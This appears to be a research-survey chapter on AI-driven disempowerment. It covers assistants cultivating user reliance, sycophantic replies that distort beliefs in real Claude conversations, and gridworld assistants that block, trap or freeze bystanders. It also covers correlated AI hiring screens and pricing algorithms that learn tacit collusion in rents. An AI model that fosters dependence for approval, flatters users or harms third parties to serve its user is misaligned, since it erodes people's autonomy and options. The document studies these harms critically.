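The model depends on approval rising with reliance. If it doesn't, α is zero and cultivation never benefits the assistant, however patient it is. A reliant user might well be easier to please, but she might also get angrier when the assistant fails, since she has no plan of her own to fall back on. Oberman assumes that reliance raises approval but does not test it.

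It also depends on patience, which real training may not produce. Developers often train assistants on people's preferences between individual replies, which may be poor evidence of effects that appear months later. An assistant trained only this way has little reason to sacrifice immediate approval for later gains. However, a company that tried several versions and kept the one that retained the most users would reward long-term effects, much as the outer loop did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

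The most surprising simplification in Oberman's calculation is that it leaves out the quality of advice. In the directions example, Rosa stops checking because the assistant is usually right. But in the calculation, the most helpful answer builds no reliance, and only the slightly worse, cultivating message does. Oberman chose this deliberately because he wanted a guarantee that would hold however good or bad the advice was.

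If helpful answers did build reliance, Rosa could become dependent even if the assistant had no incentive to make her so. If each helpful answer had an η of 0.01, an assistant that gave no weight to the future would still bring her reliance to about 0.474 after 64 answers, the same level as after 64 cultivating messages. Limiting sessions to 15 rounds would remove the incentive to cultivate reliance, but that incentive wouldn't be the cause here. Some of this reliance would be justified, because it makes sense to follow directions that are usually right. It becomes a problem if she trusts the assistant more than its accuracy warrants, or if she has no other way to get to an interview when the assistant fails.

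A single number for reliance can also mislead. If Rosa mostly asked for driving directions and followed them all, but ignored all advice about her career, ε would be high even though she still made every important decision herself. It would be low for a user who decided most things alone but let the assistant choose which job to take. Oberman calls the single number a caricature, and expects his results to hold for other patterns in which reliance grows more slowly as it rises and fades with disuse.

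The model also leaves out one of the best uses of advice, which is to help someone make a different plan. If the assistant tells Rosa to turn left, in the model she either turns left or drives the way she already had in mind. But she might also work out from the advice that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who learns from advice in this way can secure at least as much as one who doesn't, so his figures may overstate Rosa's loss. He has not established whether her loss rises steadily with reliance, as it does for someone who either obeys or ignores the advice.

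Finally, Oberman keeps Rosa's goals fixed, so his model covers an assistant that makes her less likely to finish her course, but not one that gradually persuades her she never wanted to be a bookkeeper.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the first two authors worked. By the researchers' definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

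Suppose Rosa's brother hasn't answered her last message. An assistant tells her that he obviously resents her, which is false. It then says she would be right to cut him off, and she accepts this without asking herself what she thinks. Finally, it drafts a cold message to him, which she sends even though she values staying close to her family. She is disempowered in all three ways, although she could have phoned him at any time. The definition concerns what happens to a person in a situation, whereas Oberman's concerns what she can still secure.

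Conversations rarely reveal a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these results. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Of the three kinds, this was the most common at the severe level. It usually came from the assistant agreeing too readily with something the user already believed, and the assistant rarely invented things outright.

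The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations. The low overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone like Rosa if she mainly asks for personal advice.

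The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote to partners or relatives, then returned to say they regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the assistant.

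The study gives only limited support to the idea that reliance grows with use. Users who handed over personal decisions most often did so steadily throughout the conversation, coming back for the next message or step. Distorted beliefs more often escalated. But the growth in Oberman's model can happen over months, and the researchers saw each conversation separately. They couldn't tell whether a user was more deferential in her fiftieth conversation than in her first, or what she did after closing the app. They also couldn't compare her behaviour with what she would have done without Claude, such as asking a friend who gave equally bad advice.

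Conversations with stronger signs of dependence on the assistant also showed more disempowerment potential. Dependence may make people more vulnerable, but the same model rated both from the same text, which could by itself produce some of the connection. The ratings were also fairly rough. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and the 8% figure counts conversations rated "moderate" or higher, so it could include some that a human would rate "mild".

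### What approval ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. This fits the idea that approval falls when people recognise that something has gone wrong, and that people with false beliefs often don't recognise it.

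The higher ratings could support Oberman's assumption that reliant users are easier to please. But they could also mean that people simply like replies that agree with them or decide for them. In that case the assistant loses no approval by building reliance, so c is zero and the patience threshold falls to zero too. The assistant would then have a reason to build reliance in any session with more than one round, so limiting sessions to 15 rounds wouldn't help. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they cover whole conversations and nobody rated the replies that users might have received instead.

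Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose within high-risk subjects as well as overall, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain it. The researchers don't know the cause. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and the mix of people leaving them may have changed over the year.

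A final experiment tested whether training would reward such replies. Developers often train models using scores from a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that a standard preference model scored highest from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. This is better than the user ratings would suggest, but a developer who wanted fewer disempowering replies would still need to add something to the score.

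### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out uses that undermine human autonomy, along with manipulation and the erosion of civic participation. A ban on harmful uses doesn't clearly cover Rosa, who uses her assistant as intended and gradually stops questioning it.

The October 2026 version goes further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and OpenAI added a default of supporting human agency. An assistant that followed this might show Rosa how to compare two job offers before recommending one.

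Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people where they most need help. The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. If Rosa asks for help with an angry email to an employer, the assistant can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its guess as her decision. This guidance addresses the over-agreeable replies that Sharma and colleagues found. But giving up immediate approval wouldn't by itself stop cultivation, because the assistant in Oberman's model does so to gain more approval later. The wider commitment to strengthening people's ability to act for themselves comes closer to ruling out cultivation.

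Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model with little guidance in difficult cases. Dependence produces many such cases. If Rosa asks the assistant for the hundredth time to choose her route, teaching her to read a map might annoy her more than it helps. But if she has asked it just as often whether she is a good sister, asking what she thinks might be better for her than simply answering.

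OpenAI also added guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use them to adapt to the person without letting them override the details of a request. *When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment with 360 participants that shows why this matters. In one condition, the instruction was to cancel an arrangement, but the assistant drew on earlier exchanges and wrote a letter suspending it. Participants in this condition were free to ignore the letter, but 75.0% sent it. Most of those who sent it may have come to prefer a suspension, though 11 of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

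Anthropic has a comparable constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but character might work better in situations that no rule covers. Gradual dependence may be one of them, since each request can look harmless by itself.

There is little evidence yet on whether these promises change anything for users. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said its current models did not fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied are from ten months earlier and involve another company's assistant, so they can't show whether OpenAI's approach works. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and studies that follow people across many sessions.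 A trial could give some users an assistant trained to support their agency and others an ordinary one, then compare how often each group still overruled the assistant's advice after six months.

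## How one person's assistant can reduce another person's options

Suppose Rosa has a temporary job organising training sessions in an office with only a few meeting rooms. Her manager's AI assistant runs his calendar. It learns that he sometimes needs a room at short notice, so it reserves the good slots in advance. Rosa can still ask for a room at nine, eleven, two or four, but whichever time she asks for, she increasingly gets one at five, when most of her trainees have gone home.

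Yang and colleagues use a manager's scheduling assistant like this one to introduce bystander disempowerment. A bystander is a person affected by an AI system that is working for someone else. The assistant can reduce Rosa's options without having any information about her. Its score doesn't count her choice of rooms, just as the news feed's score didn't count study time, and raising the score uses up something scarce that her choice also depends on.

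To measure the loss, Yang and colleagues take the bystander's empowerment at each moment and add it up over time, with later moments counting slightly less. They call this total J_B. Disempowerment is the total under a reference assistant minus the total under the trained one:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

Both assistants work in the same place with the same people, so any difference comes from what the assistants do. If each of Rosa's four requests would get her a different slot under the reference assistant, but all four would get her five o'clock under the trained one, she loses 2 bits each time she books.

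### When the losses outweigh the gains

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about actions that help the user and cost the bystander. Each such action costs the bystander at least δ_B. The reference assistant may sometimes take these actions too, so the theorem counts only how much more often the trained assistant takes them. That excess, added up over time, is η. The trained assistant may also do things that benefit the bystander, worth at most ε_out in total. The bystander loses overall whenever

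η × δ_B > ε_out

These symbols are unrelated to the η, δ and ε in Oberman's model of advice.

Suppose that over ten working days the manager's assistant takes the last good slot on 80% of mornings, and the reference assistant takes it on 20%. The excess is 0.6 per morning, so η is 6 if later days count in full. If each booking takes half a bit from Rosa that day, she loses 6 × 0.5 = 3 bits. The assistant might also cancel meetings the manager no longer needs, which frees some rooms and gives her back at most 2 bits. She still ends up at least 1 bit worse off. If the cancellations could give her back as much as 4 bits, we couldn't tell from the theorem whether she gains or loses.

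The theorem mostly adds up losses, which takes care when the losses last. In the paper, δ_B includes an action's later effects, so adding up losses day by day can count the same loss twice unless ε_out is large enough to correct for it. The theorem is useful because its condition can be met even when the assistant intends no harm and every booking is reasonable. Scarce rooms alone don't meet the condition, because the result depends on how often the assistant takes them.

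### The Disempower-Grid experiment

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, to find out how often trained assistants disempower bystanders. Each world is a 5×5 grid containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander are simple programs that plan a route to a goal square. When either arrives, it earns a point and its goal reappears somewhere else. Neither can walk through a box, but the assistant can move boxes.

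The assistant learned by trial and error, using one of two scores. Under "empowerment maximisation", the score was the user's empowerment three steps ahead, which doesn't require knowing where the user wants to go. Under "goal inference", the assistant was scored on helping the user reach a particular goal. Neither score included the bystander. For comparison, a reference assistant acted at random.

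The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels, and tested both scores. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
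| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of score mattered most for the most capable assistants. The differences between the two scores were small enough to be due to chance when the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it, but much too large to be chance when it could move any box. A weak assistant can do little to help its user or harm anyone else, whatever its score, while a stronger one can exploit more of what its score rewards.

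A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant then had more ways to help the user, so it was less likely to pick one that got in the bystander's way. The assistant also no longer had a body that could block a path.

### Blocking, omission and freezing

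The researchers then watched what the assistants did in the layouts where bystanders lost the most. These cases show how the harm can happen, but they are not typical.

Some assistants blocked the bystander. One that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. This happened under empowerment maximisation but not under goal inference, probably because an assistant pursuing the user's goal has less reason to stop somewhere irrelevant to that goal. Another assistant arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.

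In another layout, the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The loss from this inaction was greater when the assistant inferred the user's goal than when it maximised the user's empowerment. An assistant that maximises empowerment has at least some reason to open up the corner, since the user might go there.

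When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues think that under goal inference, the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's progress, which freezing removed. The empowerment calculation already treated the bystander's movements as random, so the assistant had less to gain by stopping them. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits the gap between 96% and 27%.

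### What the rates can and can't show

Under the paper's definition, any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, counts as disempowerment. An assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders might produce a fall in about half the layouts by chance, so the rates between 43% and 61% are hard to interpret. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence of harm. Where the rate was 27% or 31%, most bystanders had at least as much empowerment as they would have had with a random assistant.

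A random assistant is also an odd baseline. The trapped bystander counts as disempowered because random moves would sometimes have shifted the box. With no assistant, the bystander would have stayed in the corner anyway, so compared with that baseline the assistant took nothing away. In Rosa's office, the realistic alternatives to the software are no assistant or a human secretary, not a random scheduler. A diligent secretary might book the same rooms, in which case the software leaves Rosa no worse off.

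The rates also don't show how often this happens in real offices. The program that generated the layouts placed boxes next to the user's starting square, so there was usually something for the assistant to fix. The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. Rosa, by contrast, could book a month ahead or complain to her manager, but she might also stop offering the sessions.

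The researchers estimated empowerment by trying each of the bystander's possible moves equally often, then letting everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining two steps. The estimate therefore reflects how the trained assistant has already rearranged the grid, but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

### Counting the bystander's options too

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this with "joint empowerment", the sum of the two, in 110 layouts where the user and the bystander each had to collect a key before reaching a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Switching to joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the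 rest.

As a result, the user reached fewer goals than with an assistant's undivided help, and the bystander reached more. In one layout the researchers detail, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one. Similarly, Rosa's manager might get a worse room some mornings and still be glad to have the assistant.

Joint empowerment gives the two people equal weight, but in a plain sum, one person's gain can outweigh the other's loss. If the manager and Rosa have 1 bit each, the total is 2. If the manager has 3 bits and Rosa has none, the total is 3, so the assistant picks the arrangement that leaves Rosa without a choice.

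Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that gives more weight to people with less power:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here I₁, I₂ and so on are each person's power in bits, based on the goals that person could reach, and ξ sets how much extra weight people with little power get in the total. If ξ = 1 and Rosa and the manager have 1 bit each, their terms are ½ and ½, so P = −log₂ 1 = 0. If Rosa falls to zero bits, her term alone is 1, so the sum is above 1 and P is negative, however much the manager gains.

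This protection weakens as more people benefit. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer other people can make up for one person losing her last bit. With ξ = 1 that covers one other person, and with ξ = 2 it covers three. To protect Rosa in an office of 20, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 20, or about 4.3. They acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They also think a system with this objective might mislead people about one another if that raised the total, and would probably stop people from destroying it. They have not yet tested the objective in experiments.

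It is also unclear which bystanders an assistant should protect. If Rosa's own assistant gets her the last interview slot at the pharmacy, another applicant loses it. Most people would accept that as ordinary competition, and an assistant that weighed every applicant's interests equally would have little reason to help Rosa in particular. The case for protecting bystanders is stronger when the user gains little from their loss, as when the manager's assistant holds rooms that he never uses.

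### Tests with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test how agents built on language models act for people whose interests differ. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who did not approve the deals beforehand. In parallel runs that led to no real exchanges, the company randomly assigned people either a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with it paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was $12. But the people who did worse lost only money, and they had agents of their own, so the closest parallel is two managers with unequal assistants.

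Help for one person can also benefit others. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In some games, players could let an AI delegate make offers for them. Those who never used it for an offer finished 21.6% above the average for games without AI, possibly because other players' delegates offered them better trades. The evidence is weak, since the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and better bargainers may have chosen to play without help. The game also differs from Rosa's office because a trade needs the other side's agreement, whereas the manager's assistant can take a room without asking her.

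Current agents may also be too accommodating to put much pressure on the people they negotiate with. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gave agents a calendar to manage and had them negotiate with someone whose preferences were the exact opposite of their user's. The agents nearly always arranged a meeting, but on average at a time closer to the other person's ideal. Telling them to push harder for their user improved the user's results, and because the preferences were opposed, every improvement for the user made the result worse for the other person. Developers who fix this weakness could therefore make agents harder on the people they deal with. The benchmark would record that as progress, because it scores how much an agent wins for its own user and how diligently it negotiates, but doesn't count the other person's loss against the agent.

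None of these studies measures how many options a bystander loses in everyday use. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude, but left to future work how users disempower others through AI. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the agent artefacts it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge the agent's actions.

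Models sometimes refuse to help one person weaken another. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests that openly asked for such help. The models refused 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6% of requests to take that power for the user. The second rate was only 13.8% when a single person would lose power. But a manager who asks for a good room every morning isn't asking the assistant to weaken anyone, so even a model that refused every request in the test could still book the room.

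## How separate systems combine on the same person

A single system, the manager's scheduling assistant, reduced Rosa's options. But she deals with many systems at once, and tools that each do her little harm can do a lot of harm together. Employers' tools may all rate her the same way, landlords' pricing programs may respond to one another's prices, and she and the people making decisions about her may both use AI.

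### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a group of people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 60% of them. If the employers decide independently, all ten reject 0.6¹⁰ of the applicants, or 0.6%. If they all use one model with the same settings, they reject the same people, so the share rejected everywhere is 60%. If five employers share a model and the other five decide independently, each applicant faces six separate decisions, and the share rejected everywhere is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

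| How the employers decide | Separate decisions | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 10 | 0.6% |
| Five share a model, five decide independently | 6 | 4.7% |
| All share one model | 1 | 60% |

Each employer rejects 60% of its applicants in all three cases, so its own records look the same. But after nine rejections, Rosa's tenth application has a 40% chance of success if the employers decide independently and no chance if they share a model.

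*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes outcome homogenisation, which at its extreme means that every company interviews the same applicants and no company interviews the others. The paper hypothesises that outcomes become more alike when systems share components, even if the systems are not identical. In 2023, Toups and colleagues analysed machine-learning systems already in use and reported homogeneous outcomes.

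### Evidence from one hiring vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It covers 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through a vendor called pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers typically rejected those without human review.

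Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figures.

Some employers used the same model, though few applicants encountered the same one at two companies. A more common cause was probably that pymetrics let applicants take the tests only once every 330 days and reused the results. If Rosa did badly on a day when her knee hurt, every model that assessed her over the next eleven months would use those results.

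The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each person to positions that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, which only gets an application in front of a recruiter. If the models' decisions had been independent, it would have taken ten.

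Independence is a demanding standard, because some people suit fewer jobs, and ten careful recruiters would also tend to agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues reply with data from an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the agreement comes from using a single vendor.

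### Different models, similar mistakes

Even when employers use different language models, those models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them.

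Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people may have been poor candidates for the job.

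Rosa's age makes this more worrying. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models which of two invented candidates to interview, varying the name and graduation date on one profile. They counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. Tossing coins would shut out about 1% of candidates. The models' base versions, which had learned only to predict text, shut out 5.6%. After post-training, which turns a base model into a usable assistant, they shut out 17.3%.

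Most of that rise seems to have happened because post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, so they agreed more often about who was the stronger candidate. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people. The post-trained models shut out 20.1% of candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35, although the profiles differed only in the signals of age, race and gender. These percentages may not apply to hiring for a school kitchen, because real employers do not usually choose between two short profiles and the experiment covered only jobs that mostly require a degree.

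The models can also be wrong when they agree. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many language models could not consistently pick the CV of the better-qualified candidate.

### Who misses out, and how many

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Suppose each of Rosa's ten employers has one vacancy and intends to fill it. Ten people will then get jobs, whether the employers use one model or ten. Under a shared model, the first employer hires the top-ranked applicant, the second hires the next, and so on, so Rosa could lose the first job and still get the second. The 60% in the table describes people who fall below a fixed cut-off, but employers who need staff can go further down the list.

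They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one model than in many. In Kim and colleagues' simulations of a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because the few applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared models must put more people out of work, but a weaker one to the concern about control, which depends on how much Rosa can change her own prospects. Kim and colleagues found that sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. Real employers don't choose at random, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, applying to more jobs is one of the few things a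 job seeker controls, and it helps less when employers share a model.

Hedden and Raghavan do accept another objection, that a single model wastes information. Several different judges can correct one another's errors, and it is more likely that at least one of them will take a chance on an unfamiliar kind of candidate, such as a 58-year-old who has just learned bookkeeping. One remedy would be to combine many models into a single ranking, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

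### How prices can rise without an agreement

Unlike the screening tools that assess Rosa, pricing programs react to one another, because the best rent for one landlord to charge depends on what the others charge.

Suppose two landlords with spare flats compete for 20 tenants who can move every month, and each landlord's program sets the rent at either $1,000 or $1,200. If the rents are equal, each landlord gets ten tenants. If they differ, the landlord with the lower rent gets 16.

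| This landlord's rent | The other's rent | Tenants | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 10 | $12,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,200 | 16 | $16,000 |
| $1,200 | $1,000 | 4 | $4,800 |

A program that considers only the current month does best by charging $1,000, whatever the other does. With two such programs, Rosa pays $1,000.

Now suppose each program takes later months into account, and responds to the other's rent cut by charging $1,000 for three months before going back up. The landlord who cuts earns $16,000 in the first month and $10,000 in each of the next three, or $46,000 in total. Leaving the rent at $1,200 would have brought in $48,000. A program that learns by trial and error will tend to stop cutting rents because cuts reduce income. Both rents then stay at $1,200, and Rosa pays an extra $2,400 a year. The programs have exchanged no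 messages, and nobody at either company told them to cooperate.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs can learn this behaviour for themselves by having simple learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut by keeping prices low for a limited period, then gradually raising them again. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case in which systems do exactly what their designers asked and still cause harm together. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices quickly, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions could substantially change how high those prices were.

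These experiments show that high prices can arise this way, but not how often they do in a real city. With hundreds of landlords, a rent cut by one is harder to notice and less worth responding to. But tenants can't move every month, so a landlord also gains less from a cut.

### The RealPage cases

The best-known dispute over rent software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose products recommend rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and included features designed to limit rent decreases and align prices. If the allegations are true, the landlords' programs did not need to discover one another's behaviour by trial and error, as those in the simulations did, because the information passed through one company. People would also have designed part of the price alignment, which would make RealPage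 a poor example of a harm that nobody intended.

In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to a court's approval. It would set separate rules for model training and runtime operation (Justice Department, 2025). The software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and could be trained on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and accept a monitor. According to Newsday, the deal involves no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, and landlords were always free to ignore the software's suggestions.

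Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who paid rent in buildings licensed to use the software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, and renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists dozens of property companies that settled, but not RealPage. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right.

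Other cases continue. In July 2026, a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, DC could seek fines and court orders but could not bring claims on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves a group of states with nothing to sue over, and those states have asked a court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District of Columbia's case, as Law360 reported in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

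Even if courts enforce all the federal terms, those terms mainly restrict private data and features that link users of one company's software. Two landlords with unrelated programs could still both end up charging $1,200 by watching each other's advertisements.

### AI on both sides of a decision

When Rosa's assistant writes her applications, the employer may use AI to read them. Because applications are easier to write, people send more of them, and each one looks as though its sender put effort into it. The employer receives more letters than anyone can read, so it relies more on software and gives the letters less weight. Rosa then has to apply to more places. Trivedi and colleagues describe adjustments of this kind, in which candidates change their CVs and recruiters change their criteria, but do not measure them.

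Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton measured part of this process in an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers in an online labour market. They found that automated help with writing a CV raised a person's chance of being hired by 8%, and that employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. This is evidence that the help works for those who get it, though some of the gain may have come at the expense of applicants who didn't.

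Galdin and Silbert used data from the platform Freelancer.com to study what happens once everyone has such help. Employers there were willing to pay more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job, until language models became widely available. The researchers then built a model of the market and estimated that if written applications carried no information at all, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

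If Rosa is a capable bookkeeper who used to write excellent letters, she has lost a way to show her ability, though the same change may help an equally capable bookkeeper who writes badly. Neither study included employers who also screen with AI, so both leave open whether automating the other side too would make up for the damage or add to it.

A similar sequence can happen in insurance. Suppose Rosa needs a knee operation. The hospital's software drafts a request, the insurer's software rejects it because a detail is missing, and the hospital's software drafts an appeal. The extra round costs either organisation almost nothing, but Rosa spends two more weeks in pain. The same software could also help her by getting the paperwork right the first time. To find out whether it more often delays or helps patients, researchers would need to compare approvals, waiting times and patients' health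 before and after both sides automated.

### When one system's output becomes another's input

*The Confluence of Influence*, an essay about an invented patient called Margaret, follows one blood-pressure reading through several systems. Her health app suggests a change of medication, and her grocery service swaps her usual crackers for a low-sodium brand. Her daughter's health dashboard drafts a worried text message, and her insurer moves her to a different risk tier. The essay compares these combined responses to drugs that are safe alone but not together. Margaret's story shows how separate systems could combine in this way, though it is not evidence that they do.

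Something similar could happen to Rosa. Screening tools reject her for several months, which leaves a gap in her CV, and the next tool gives her a lower score because of it. With no wages, she pays her rent late, and software at another building rejects her rental application because of the late payments. Each program uses true facts about her, but earlier programs helped create those facts, and later ones can't detect that.

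Losses can also combine when the systems share no data. Suppose Rosa has no car and must live near her work. She could work at the library or the pharmacy in the town centre, or at the school kitchen or the warehouse on the edge of town. Each area has two flats she can afford, so she has eight workable combinations of job and flat, four in each area.

If a screening tool rules out the jobs at the library and the pharmacy, she still has four pairs on the edge of town. If rent software prices her out of the two flats on the edge, she still has four pairs in the centre. But if both happen, she has no pairs left, because the remaining jobs are on the edge and the remaining flats are in the centre. Someone who examined either system alone would find that it removed only half of her options.

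Neither operator could have found this in its own data, because the employers don't know what Rosa can afford and the landlord doesn't know where she has applied. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that such harms come from interactions between parts that may each be unproblematic, but it offers no data on how common they are. In Rosa's case, nobody need be responsible for the combined effect, since each operator answers only for its own part.

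### When systems offset one another

Combining systems doesn't always make things worse. If the rent software had priced Rosa out of the centre instead of the edge, she would have lost only flats that were already no use to her, because the jobs near them had gone. She would still have had four pairs, the same number as with the screening tool alone.

Her own assistant can also undo some of the harm. Someone who needs 25 applications instead of ten might give up if each one takes an evening, but an assistant can draft the extra 15 in minutes. This helps less if every applicant does it, because employers then have more applications to screen.

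Competition may also help. If a widely used model wrongly rejects people like Rosa, an employer who judges applicants differently can hire good workers its rivals have overlooked. But the employer must first discover the mistake, and hiring someone every other employer has turned down takes some confidence.

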